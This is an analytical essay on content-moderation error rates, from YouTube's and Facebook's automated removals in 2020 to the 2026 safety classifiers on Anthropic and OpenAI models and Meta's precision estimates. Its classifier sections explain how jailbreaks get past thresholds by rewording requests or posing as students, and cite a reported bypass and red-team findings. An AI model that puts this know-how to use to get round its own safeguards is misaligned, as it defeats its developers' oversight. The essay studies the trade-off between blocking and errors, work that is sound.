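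YouTube's comment removals tripled from 694 million in the first quarter to 2.1 billion in the second. The loss of reviewers can't easily explain this rise, because software had already flagged more than 99% of removed comments in late 2018 and early 2019, according to Google's log. More spam, more commenting or a change to the filters may have contributed, and any of these could have raised video removals too.

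### What the appeals can show

The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of all the videos YouTube removed that quarter. If YouTube was right to reinstate them, at least roughly 1.4% of removals were mistaken. The true share could be far higher, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals and nobody reported how many of the 11.1 million that weren't appealed were wrong.

| Assumed error rate among removals that nobody appealed | Total wrongful removals | Share of all removals |
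|---|---|---|
| 0% | 161,000 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 1.3 million | 11% |
| 50% | 5.7 million | 50% |

The top row is almost certainly too low. With far fewer reviewers, some flagged videos that people would normally have cleared must have come down, and most of their owners probably never appealed. Three-quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, according to MyJoyOnline (2020). Creators who lost a video that hardly anyone had watched, and received no strike, had little reason to complain. Withholding strikes may therefore have reduced both the harm from mistakes and the number that came to light.

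The figures in the bottom row are probably too high. People who believe they followed the rules are more likely to appeal than people who upload spam, so errors should be more common among appealed removals than among the rest. Most of YouTube's removals were also in categories where many uploaders would have had a weak case: child safety (34%), spam and misleading content (28%), and nudity or sexual content (15%).

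The reinstatement rate doubled partly because an appeal in the second quarter was often the first time a person had looked at the video. Before the pandemic, a person had usually looked at a flagged video before YouTube removed it, and on appeal another person decided whether to overrule the first. We would expect more reversals if software was making mistakes that a reviewer would previously have caught. However, the share of removals that people appealed hardly changed, so a company that watched only the appeal rate would have seen almost no sign of a problem.

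A reinstatement rate of 50% means that YouTube restored half of the videos whose removal was appealed. Calculating the false positive rate, the share of harmless videos that were removed, would require knowing how many harmless videos the filters checked. The reinstatement rate also does not measure precision, the share of removals that were correct, because the appealed videos were not a random sample of removals.

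According to Google's *Transparency Report*, creators have 30 days to appeal, so an appeal or reinstatement in one quarter can involve a video removed in the quarter before. The "before" figures also include about two weeks of YouTube's new policy, which began on March 16. Both problems make the comparison between quarters less precise, but neither looks large enough to explain a fourfold rise in reinstatements.

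YouTube began to bring back more reviewers in September 2020. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that its caution might have led to a "slightly higher number of videos coming down", according to Tubefilter. The number of removals had reached a quarterly record. Mohan wanted people to make the finer judgements, especially about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. The return was only partial, and in March 2021 YouTube still warned in its transparency report that relying more on software meant removing more content that might not break its rules, as TRT World reported.

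### Where Facebook removed less

Facebook's figures both rose and fell. The figures below for the first two quarters come mainly from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) and Facebook's August report. The third-quarter figures come from the company's next report, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020).

| Posts acted on | January–March | April–June | July–September |
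|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 809,000 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |

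On Instagram, action against suicide and self-injury content fell by almost 80%, even though Zuckerberg had promised in March to put more people on that work. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, said in August that this happened because the company relied heavily on people to review such posts and to improve the software that looked for similar ones, and because the material was too graphic to review at home. Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020) records that the company had begun to bring a small number of reviewers back to offices to review it.

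The recovery in the third quarter supports that explanation. If people had simply posted less about self-harm in the spring, the total would not necessarily have returned to its old level as review capacity recovered. Better detection may also have contributed to the recovery. The evidence from Facebook itself is less clear, because the number of posts it acted on in the same category had already fallen from 5 million in late 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020. The later drop to 911,000 may partly be a continuation of that decline.

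Hate speech removals on Facebook followed a different pattern. They more than doubled in the second quarter and stayed high in the third, so a temporary shortage of reviewers is not the obvious cause. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020), the company credits better detection in English and wider automation in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. Its software found 89% of the removed posts before users reported them in the first quarter, and 95% in the second. Based on those shares, removals prompted by user reports stayed at roughly one million, and almost all the growth came from posts that software found first.

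That fits Facebook's account of why removals rose, but it doesn't show that the additional removals were correct. A journalist from the French newspaper Les Echos asked Rosen whether people stuck at home had also been posting more hate speech, as French campaign groups believed. Rosen again attributed the rise to automation, but Facebook didn't publish its first estimate of how much hate speech users saw until November, too late for a comparison with the months before the pandemic.

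Facebook also lost much of its ability to measure its own mistakes. It could not always offer appeals, and the number of appeals fell close to zero in every category. Anyone using appeals to measure over-enforcement would have concluded that the problem had almost disappeared. For violent content and adult nudity, Facebook could not estimate how much rule-breaking material remained visible, which is the usual way to check how much enforcement has missed. Rosen explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, May 2020 Edition* that the company had put removing harmful content ahead of measuring its efforts.

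Some evidence of the errors survives in the posts Facebook restored without an appeal. In the second quarter, it restored 533,000 posts that it had removed under its terrorism rules and 135,000 that it had removed under its rules on organised hate, equal to about 6% and 3% of the posts it acted on in each category that quarter. Facebook said its staff had looked for patterns in users' disagreement with its decisions and restored posts where appropriate.

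Restorations are also an imprecise count of mistakes. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* describes a later case in which the company clarified its nudity policy and then restored posts it had removed under the previous version. Such a restoration may mean that the rule was too broad, rather than that the software misapplied it.

Twitter had published no comparable figures when YouTube and Facebook reported theirs, so its warning is harder to test. The company had widened its definition of harmful content in response to the pandemic, which could have increased removals. But it may still have been missing a lot of hate speech. French groups that campaign against racism and antisemitism reported over 40% more hate speech on Twitter and said that the company had removed less than 12% of it.

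### Missing records of the Syrian war

People outside the companies could sometimes detect removals that no one had appealed. Syrian Archive, a non-profit group, saves copies of videos that may document human rights abuses. Each month it runs a program to check whether the originals are still online, so it can detect a removal even if the person who posted the video doesn't notice or complain.

In May 2020 the group found that more than 350,000 videos had disappeared from YouTube, compared with 200,000 a year earlier, according to Taipei Times (2020). Its researcher Jeff Deutch said the takedown rate had risen from 13% at the start of the year to 20% by the time of the report. That is an increase of about half, though Deutch described it as a rough doubling.

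Baraa Razzouk, a student journalist in Idlib, had spent years filming protests, bombings and daily life. In June 2020 YouTube began to delete the videos. After a reporter asked about the account, YouTube admitted a mistake and restored 17 of them. Razzouk had not appealed, and nobody contested 97% of removals, so YouTube probably would not have corrected these errors if the reporter hadn't asked.

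Deleting such videos can deprive investigators of evidence. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander based mainly on footage from social media. If a platform deletes a similar video before investigators can copy it, they may not know it ever existed.

Syrian Archive's figures have limits too. Not every missing video was wrongly removed, since some uploaders delete their own work and some footage does break the rules. The losses also began well before the pandemic. TIME's *These Tech Companies Managed to Eradicate ISIS Content* reported that 16% of the group's 1.7 million archived videos had already disappeared, many of them in 2017, when YouTube began using software to find extremist material. The later rise fits YouTube's admission that it accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism, but the group had no comparable videos unaffected by the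 new policy to measure the rise against.

Human review had not reliably protected this material either. In late 2019 Facebook's software and some of its users flagged Eye on Alhasakah, a page that reported on the war to 50,000 followers. A human moderator then wrongly banned it. Facebook restored the page about 12 weeks later, after TIME asked about it.

### The Facebook spam-filter failure

On March 17, the day after the companies' warnings, Facebook began to block links to legitimate news about the pandemic. Users could not share an Atlantic article supporting social distancing or an Axios report on the closure of polling stations in Ohio. Facebook also blocked fundraisers for bar workers, and told users that their posts broke its spam rules.

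Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, suggested that this might be the start of machine learning "going nuts with less human oversight", according to Gizmodo's *Automated Facebook Anti-Spam System Goes Hog Wild, Blocks Links Including Covid-19 Info*. Rosen replied that the cause was a bug in an anti-spam system, unrelated to staffing.

Facebook's explanation is plausible. Zuckerberg told reporters the next day that a completely separate system handled spam and that software already made about 98% of spam removals, so sending reviewers home should have changed little. The failure affected posts on many subjects, not only the pandemic. Facebook restored the posts by the following day, while it was still short of reviewers.

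But outsiders could not verify much of the company's account. Zuckerberg ruled out staffing as the cause while engineers were still investigating. A spokesperson did not explain what had caused the failure or how Facebook had fixed it, according to Sophos' *Facebook accidentally blocks genuine COVID-19 news*. Even if the reviewers' absence did not cause the bug, a full staff might have noticed it sooner.

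Some of the wrongful removals that week coincided with the shift to automation but were not caused by it. A bug also differs from a deliberately low threshold, because it can make a spam filter block a newspaper article without catching any more spam.

### Separating the causes

Marc Faddoul, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called the shift to automated moderation a "forced experiment" in Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation*. The experiment was poorly controlled because many other things changed in the same weeks.

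Traffic rose sharply. Zuckerberg reported in March that calls on WhatsApp and Messenger had more than doubled. If people also post twice as much, a platform will remove roughly twice as many posts, both rightly and wrongly, even if its error rates stay the same. The platforms also changed their rules. Facebook removed more than 7 million pieces of Covid-19 misinformation between April and June, and YouTube was removing videos that discouraged people from seeking medical treatment. Meanwhile, the companies were improving their classifiers and extending them to more languages.

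These changes make the rise in total removals weak evidence about the loss of reviewers. YouTube's reinstatement rate is better evidence, because more traffic alone would not explain why half of all appeals succeeded instead of a quarter. New rules could have contributed if reviewers and software applied them differently, but YouTube also said publicly that it had accepted more errors to miss fewer violations. The reinstatement rate and this statement make it very likely that a larger share of YouTube's removals were wrong, but we can't tell from them how much larger.

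No published study appears to isolate the effect of the 2020 staffing change. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) came closest in method, with a study of 412 million Facebook comments. It used a regression discontinuity design, which here compares comments that scored just above a cutoff for moderation with comments that scored just below it. These comments should be alike in most respects, so a difference in what the commenters do afterwards probably results from the moderation. The design was "fuzzy" because crossing the cutoff made moderation more likely but not certain.

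In one study, deleting a comment reduced its author's later rule-breaking, while hiding one had little detectable effect. This is evidence about how automated moderation changes behaviour, but it doesn't show how many deletions were mistaken or whether that number rose when the reviewers went home.

The return of reviewers might have allowed a better test. Rosen told reporters in August 2020 that Facebook's review partners were in countries at different stages of the pandemic and that some offices could reopen before others. Researchers could have compared error rates for content handled by teams that returned early and teams that returned late, which would have helped separate the effects of staffing from those of changes that affected every country at once. The comparison would have required people to label random samples of removed posts before and after each return, the kind of measurement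 Meta later used for its precision figures.

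## What happened when AI developers set their classifiers wide in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model that it thought might meaningfully help someone plan a serious cyberattack. Anthropic also worried that its model could help someone develop a biological weapon. Neither company had a classifier that could reliably tell dangerous requests from ordinary professional work, so both chose to block or downgrade many requests that were probably harmless.

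The AI developers' announcements give clear dates and reasons. The numbers are harder to interpret because the companies mostly reported how far blocking had fallen, and rarely how much of it had been mistaken.

### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It also gave a small group of vetted security organisations the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. For everyone else, classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that flagged requests went automatically to a weaker model. That model was Opus 4.8, and Anthropic later switched a separate safeguard, on work to develop AI models, to the same kind of fallback.

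Biology had the broadest restrictions. Anthropic's earlier filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and the company was no longer certain that this was enough. It worried about well-resourced groups, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It outperformed specialised protein models without explicit training for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 "for the time being".

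The company said it wanted to release the model quickly, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It later wrote that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. This is a fairly good argument, because a biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than the day before the launch, while people in other fields gained a better model. The biologist was worse off only compared with having a precise classifier, which did not yet exist. The argument weakens over time, though, because people come to depend on a model and their competitors in other fields have it too.

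Anthropic reported on launch day that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The figure therefore came from early data and could not describe general use. It also includes both correct and mistaken fallbacks. A session may be one short question or hours of programming, so the share of requests affected could be much lower than 5%.

The rate on a single topic can be much higher than an average like this, and outside tests suggest that it was. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Test questions are not a sample of what people ask, so the rates for actual users in those fields may have been lower.

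Users complained that the classifiers blocked questions about mitochondria and mRNA vaccines, and the word "hello". A filter that covers nearly all of biology will block the first two. Something other than the greeting may have triggered the third block, because the classifiers also check files and other text that the model reads.

Security professionals had similar complaints. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which provides cybersecurity training, told the news site CSO that Fable 5 rerouted routine tasks that defenders do after an attack, such as incident response and basic forensics. Such reports show that ordinary work was wrongly blocked, but they can't be used to calculate how often.

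### How the safety margin works

At the end of June, Anthropic explained the safety margin with a diagram that arranges cybersecurity requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which both defenders and attackers do. The safety margin consists of probably harmless requests that the classifiers also block. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

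The margin protects against ordinary classifier errors, because a harmful request that looks somewhat safer than it is will still be blocked. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose ambiguous requests score between 0.5 and 0.8 and harmful ones score higher (the numbers are invented). A company that wanted to block only those two groups would set the threshold at 0.5. An attacker who found wording that lowered a score by 0.25 could then take an ambiguous request from 0.6 to 0.35 and get an answer. A threshold of 0.2 would still block the reworded request, but it would also block a programmer's ordinary debugging question that scores 0.3.

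Anthropic argues that most jailbreaks get only a little past the boundary, so with a wide margin the attacker reaches only a task that the company never thought dangerous. There was good evidence at launch that Fable 5 resisted jailbreaks. Participants in an external bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Because these results concern all the safeguards together, they don't show how much of the resistance came from the margin, or whether half the margin would have worked nearly as well.

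### The suspension and the stricter cyber classifier

The US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and on June 12, three days after the launch, it applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

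In between, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new cybersecurity classifier, which blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. Poireault (2026) led with this figure in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic also said that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

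By Anthropic's own account, the stricter classifier prevented little harm. The company found that the bypass gave users nothing they could not have got from weaker models, and it placed the behaviour inside the safety margin. Under the cost rule described earlier, a block prevents little harm when people can get the same answer elsewhere. But Anthropic had lost its newest model for almost three weeks because of a miss. A company that expects such a loss will block more, even if the public gains very little. Laws that punish platforms for each unlawful post they leave up have the same effect, as Douek argued.

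This account comes from Anthropic, which was subject to the order and had reason to play down the bypass. The government may have had concerns that it did not publish. Anthropic does not say that officials required the new classifier before lifting the controls, but it does say that it trained the classifier while working closely with them, and the controls ended when the classifier was ready. Government pressure therefore very likely raised the number of false positives, though by an unknown amount.

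The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US Department of Commerce body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the first version was hardly negligent, and the change shows how one publicised miss can outweigh a good overall record.

### Rewriting the rules instead of moving the threshold

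On August 7 Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Raising the threshold on the old one would have been a quicker way to let more questions through, but a threshold treats all requests with the same score alike.

Suppose, with scores that are also invented, that the old classifier gave a student's question about mitochondria 0.60 because it had learned to treat biology as suspicious, and gave a disguised request for help with a dangerous virus 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both. Raising it to 0.58 allows the virus request but still blocks the student's question. Any threshold high enough to allow the student's question also allows the virus request.

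Anthropic instead changed what the classifier had learned:

1. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed content from blocked content, and described harmless uses in detail.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. Anthropic produced new training data that followed the revised rules.
4. It retrained the classifier on the data and checked that it still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research requests. "Dual-use" means that the same work could serve good or bad ends.

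After retraining, the student's question might score 0.05 and the virus request 0.70, so the old threshold of 0.5 would separate them correctly. The classifier has moved to a better ROC curve instead of moving along the old one.

A written exception can also create a new weakness. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A rule that allows educational questions gives them a reason to write like students. If the classifier learns to recognise the style of a student's question better than its content, it will miss more dangerous requests. Developers can find out whether this has happened only by having people try to exploit the new exceptions.

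Anthropic's explanation combines a narrower rule with a better classifier. Its diagram shows the boundary moving towards the harmful end, so the system blocks less of the margin. Anthropic also says the classifier has become better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. Moving the boundary would reduce fallbacks even if the classifier had not improved.

### What the 85% figure measures

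In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Students, doctors and people with everyday health questions were supposed to benefit most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

The fall in fallbacks of every kind was smaller and varied widely. Secondary reports give it as 67%, 55%, 17% or 7%, depending on the product. Differences in what people use each product for could explain most of this. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% everywhere and other fallbacks stayed the same, then

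fall in all fallbacks = 85% × biology's share of fallbacks

A fall of 67% implies that biology had caused about 79% of the fallbacks on that product, while a fall of 7% implies about 8%. The smallest falls probably occurred where people mainly write software and most fallbacks concern cybersecurity, so the August update changed very little for those users.

A drop in fallbacks is also different from a drop in the false positive rate. Suppose the old classifier sent 1,000 biology requests to the weaker model, of which 20 were dangerous, and the new one sends 150. If those 150 include all 20 dangerous requests, wrongful fallbacks fell from 980 to 130 and the classifier still caught every dangerous request. If they include none, wrongful fallbacks fell to 150 and every dangerous request got through. Fallbacks drop by 85% in both cases. Anthropic did not publish the new classifier's miss rate,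 which would show which case is closer to the truth. It said the classifier still "generally" fires on harmful content, which could describe a wide range of miss rates.

Anthropic described the 85% reduction in two ways. The August post applied the figure to biology-related fallbacks in general. Later, when it launched Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the updated classifier fired 85% less often for "benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". The two reductions would be nearly equal if almost all the fallbacks had been on simple, harmless questions, which is plausible for a filter that blocked nearly everything in biology. But a reader can't tell which one Anthropic measured.

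The improvement is still clear, because a classifier that had blocked nearly all biology must have blocked many harmless questions, and most of the 85% very likely consists of such mistakes. It is not known how many mistakes remain or whether the change let more dangerous requests through.

### The 5.1 and 5.2 updates

Fable 5.1 brought the first reported loosening in cybersecurity since the stricter classifier of July. Anthropic announced that its safeguards would "block 60% fewer false positives", and ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* also reported a cut in false positives. Later in the announcement, however, Anthropic wrote that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, a figure that includes correct interventions. Part of the fall came from newly allowing users to search for software vulnerabilities.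 Requests for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still went to an Opus model.

The baseline matters because the classifier had become stricter in July. Suppose it had made 100 interventions per thousand sessions at launch and 150 after July (again, invented figures). A 60% cut from 150 would leave 60, only 40% below the launch level. Anthropic's announcement compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", while the system card says Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. The card's comparison means the update did more than undo July's tightening, but does not show how much more. The card adds that the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model.

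Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again credits strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards with making Fable safe to offer to everyone. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If those two subjects accounted for all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Biology had been the most heavily restricted subject at launch, but by Fable 5.1 programmers and security workers probably met most of the blocks.

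| Update | Reported fall | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| Biology classifier, August | about 85% | Biology fallbacks, in tests across its products |
| Fable 5.1 | about 60% | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |
| Fable 5.2 | about 55% | Blocks in early testing on Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork |

Cybersecurity blocks clearly fell, but these figures don't give a reliable total. Two successive cuts of 60% would mean 84% fewer blocks, but the first cut applies to one product and the second to three, and the starting point is uncertain. Anthropic also said that Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as those of Fable 5.1. If that is right, the later reduction came from better classification rather than from accepting more misses.

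Several other things changed during these months. The public had used Fable 5 for only about three days before the suspension, so there was little ordinary traffic for a baseline. Subscribers could at first use the model at no extra cost, but after July 7 they had to buy usage credits. People who pay for each use may ask for different things, perhaps more programming and fewer casual health questions. Biologists who kept getting the weaker model may have stopped trying, which would reduce fallbacks without any change to the classifier.

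By August, the fallback model for flagged biology questions had also changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. This doesn't change a given question's score, but someone who gets a good answer from Opus 5 has less reason to reword the question and trigger a second fallback. Each mistaken fallback also does less harm, so the number of fallbacks alone understates how much the situation improved for biology users. Pogorelec noted that cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8 in November, so security workers didn't get this benefit.

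Running the old and new classifiers on the same saved requests would remove most of these problems, which remain in a comparison of blocks per session before and after a release because the people, their tasks and the model may all have changed.

### OpenAI's rerouting of cyber requests

OpenAI had made a similar choice four months before Anthropic. On February 5 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming tool Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a level at which a model could automate serious attacks or find and exploit important flaws. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but it took precautions because the model had passed all three of its tests for the level and it could not rule out the possibility.

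A monitor checked prompts and responses in two stages. A fast classifier first decided whether the text concerned cybersecurity, using a threshold set to catch at least 90% of such text. A second model then judged how dangerous the text was. OpenAI sent some high-risk traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that this might affect developers and security professionals while the company adjusted its classifiers.

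OpenAI published the kind of figures that were missing from Anthropic's August update. The last column below follows from the precision.

| Text checked by the second stage | Recall | Precision | Wrong flags per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | 1.7 |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% | 3.1 |

On these tests, most of what the monitor flagged did not belong in the categories that OpenAI wanted to block. The company said it had accepted lower precision to get high recall. But the test set consisted of hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and requests on the border between low and high risk. In ordinary use, harmless requests are easier to clear, which would raise precision, but dangerous requests are much rarer, which would lower it. We therefore can't tell from these figures what share of rerouted requests was harmless.

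Despite its low precision, the monitor missed 22% of the dangerous prompts in the hard test. In a separate exercise, outside testers spent about 2,150 hours deliberately looking for gaps in an earlier version and found 132 cases that it should have blocked. A system can flag many harmless prompts and also miss many dangerous ones, and OpenAI set its threshold while the monitor still needed work.

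OpenAI expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but gave no figure. In February, a bug made the system mistakenly flag some users for cyber abuse. OpenAI appears to have fixed it, and most affected users did not have to do anything to regain access to the newer model.

People outside OpenAI had difficulty telling the bug from the policy. *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, describes a paying user who noticed on February 12 that Codex had become slower and was behaving differently. The user's logs showed that GPT-5.2 was answering. The user later wrote that the newer model was back. Either the bug or the policy could explain what happened, and OpenAI's notices of rerouting had at first appeared only in a test version of one program. Facebook's spam-filter failure in March 2020 had caused the same confusion, because a software fault coincided with a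 real change in moderation.

Rerouting was still in use at the end of April, when *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide on a personal blog, described how a high-risk signal sent the entire request to GPT-5.2. OpenAI changed the procedure with GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, a flagged request on certain versions of that model now waits while an automated system checks it further. If the response passes, the user gets it from the original model; if not, the user sees a message that the system can't show the content. Users who don't want to wait can choose a faster, less capable model.

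This is a clear improvement for users whose harmless requests pass the check, since they lose some time but keep the better answer. It may be worse for users whose harmless requests fail, because they now get no answer, while GPT-5.2 might have given a usable one. OpenAI has published no figures on how often either happens.

The company has also only partly carried out a plan it announced in February to move from checks on whole accounts to checks on single requests in most cases. The temporary account-wide checks described earlier still apply with GPT-5.6.

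### How this compares with 2020

YouTube widened its automated enforcement in 2020 because it had lost the reviewers who could correct its software. Anthropic and OpenAI had no such loss, but their models had become more capable, so the same classifier error could now do more damage. All three companies faced more difficult decisions than they could make accurately, and all three chose to make more mistakes rather than stop. But YouTube could hardly have closed its site for six months, while the AI developers chose their own release dates. Lack of time to build a better classifier is therefore a weaker excuse for them, although competition may leave them less freedom than they appear to have.

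The sizes of the two changes can't be compared. YouTube removed about 27% more videos in the second quarter of 2020 than a year earlier, and its reinstatement rate reached 50%. Fable 5 was new in June 2026, so it had no earlier period for comparison. The best comparison would have been of the cyber classifier on the same model before and after July 1, but Anthropic published no figure for it.

Corrections came faster in 2026 than in 2020. YouTube began to bring back more reviewers in September 2020, about six months after it sent them home, and was still warning of extra mistakes in March 2021. Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier 59 days after launch, and the model had been offline for 19 of those days. Retraining a classifier doesn't depend on reopening offices. However, YouTube also restored 161,000 videos it had removed by mistake, while Anthropic's update helped only people who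 asked their questions afterwards.

Anthropic faced pressure from both the government and its customers. A government order led to a stricter cyber classifier in less than three weeks. The loosening with Fable 5.1 took longer, and Anthropic presented it partly as a response to customers' complaints about safeguards. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that operators correct such errors only when a powerful outsider intervenes. But paying customers have some leverage, and most people who post on a platform are not its customers.

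In one respect the AI developers were more open than the platforms had been. Anthropic said on the first day that it was blocking harmless requests on purpose, and later drew a diagram showing where. OpenAI published unflattering precision figures. But neither company released totals like YouTube's for removals, appeals and reinstatements. Readers can work out a minimum number of mistakes from YouTube's totals, but not from a percentage fall whose starting point is unpublished.

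Anthropic had the data to produce better figures. When Fable 5 launched, the company began keeping all of the model's traffic for 30 days, partly to identify and reduce false positives. Experts could have labelled a random sample of the blocked requests to estimate precision, and a much larger sample of the allowed ones to look for misses. This became harder with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic let eligible business customers use without having their data retained.

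## What companies' own error counts show

In December 2025 Meta began publishing worldwide estimates of how many of its removals are wrong. YouTube released no such estimates in 2020, and neither did Anthropic in 2026, so outsiders had to infer errors from appeals or from changes in the number of blocks. Meta's estimates are better evidence, although Meta produces them itself and they cover only wrong removals, not violating content that it failed to remove.

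### How Meta estimates its mistakes

Meta bases its precision figures on the relabelled samples described earlier, which it draws in several languages. A different sample would give a slightly different answer, so Meta gives the estimate as a range with 95% confidence. A simple random sample of about 3,500 removals is enough to measure a precision near 90% to within one percentage point either way, even on a platform that removes hundreds of millions of posts.

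Appeals don't show how many removals were mistakes. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy examined why Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content had roughly doubled to 66.6 million in late 2024. The number of appeals stayed level but successful appeals more than doubled, so at least some of the extra removals were probably mistakes. Davy could not say how many, because many people never appeal and some groups appeal more readily than others. A random sample of removals avoids this problem because it includes posts by people who never appealed. In 2019, a group of experts commissioned by Facebook asked the company to publish precision and recall.

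Meta also estimates its total number of wrongful removals. *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company calculates the mistakes for each type of rule and then adds them up. Suppose Facebook removes 300 million posts for spam with 95% precision, and 8 million for violence and incitement with 70% precision. (The volumes are realistic, but the precision figures are invented.) That makes 15 million mistakes on spam and 2.4 million on violence. Overall precision is about 94%, and applying that figure to the violence removals would give only about 450,000 mistakes. A single figure for all of Facebook mostly reflects whatever Facebook removes most often, and can hide a much worse record on political or violent speech.

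The main weakness is that Meta checks its own decisions against its own rules, so a harmless post removed under an overly broad rule counts as a correct removal. If the labellers misread a rule in the same way as the reviewers who enforced it, the estimate also misses the resulting errors.

The way reviewers label posts can also change. In late 2025 the measured share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity rose by about half, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to new training and procedures for reviewers. Reviewers who label more posts as violating will probably do the same with removed posts, which would raise measured precision without any change in what Meta takes down. Small changes in precision are therefore weak evidence of a change in enforcement.

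### Meta's figures from 2024 to 2026

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of posts a day, and its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes.

In January 2025 the company changed its approach. It raised the thresholds of its filters, audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes. It also required several layers of review before some removals. For less serious violations, it began to rely more on user reports before taking action.

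Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gave an update for the United States, and *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) was the first to give worldwide precision. The latest figures are in the company's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Period | Coverage | What Meta reported |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | All actions except those against large spam attacks | 10% to 20% possibly mistaken |
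| Late 2024 to March 2025 | United States | Mistakes cut by half |
| By mid-2025 | United States | Mistakes down by more than 75% |
| July–September 2025 | Worldwide | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram |
| October–December 2025 | Worldwide | Rate of mistakes steady, apart from a bug |
| End of June 2026 | Worldwide | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram |

Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* that there were more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 wrongful removals a day. Meta emphasized that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both descriptions are accurate. Since nearly all posts are harmless, the 0.1% is close to a false positive rate, which is the chance that an ordinary user's post will be removed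 by mistake. Once a post has been removed, the chance that the removal was a mistake is roughly one in ten, based on the precision figure.

The bug in late 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called "a very brief period". If that period was a week, the quarter's total would have risen by about 8%, or some 4 million wrongful removals.

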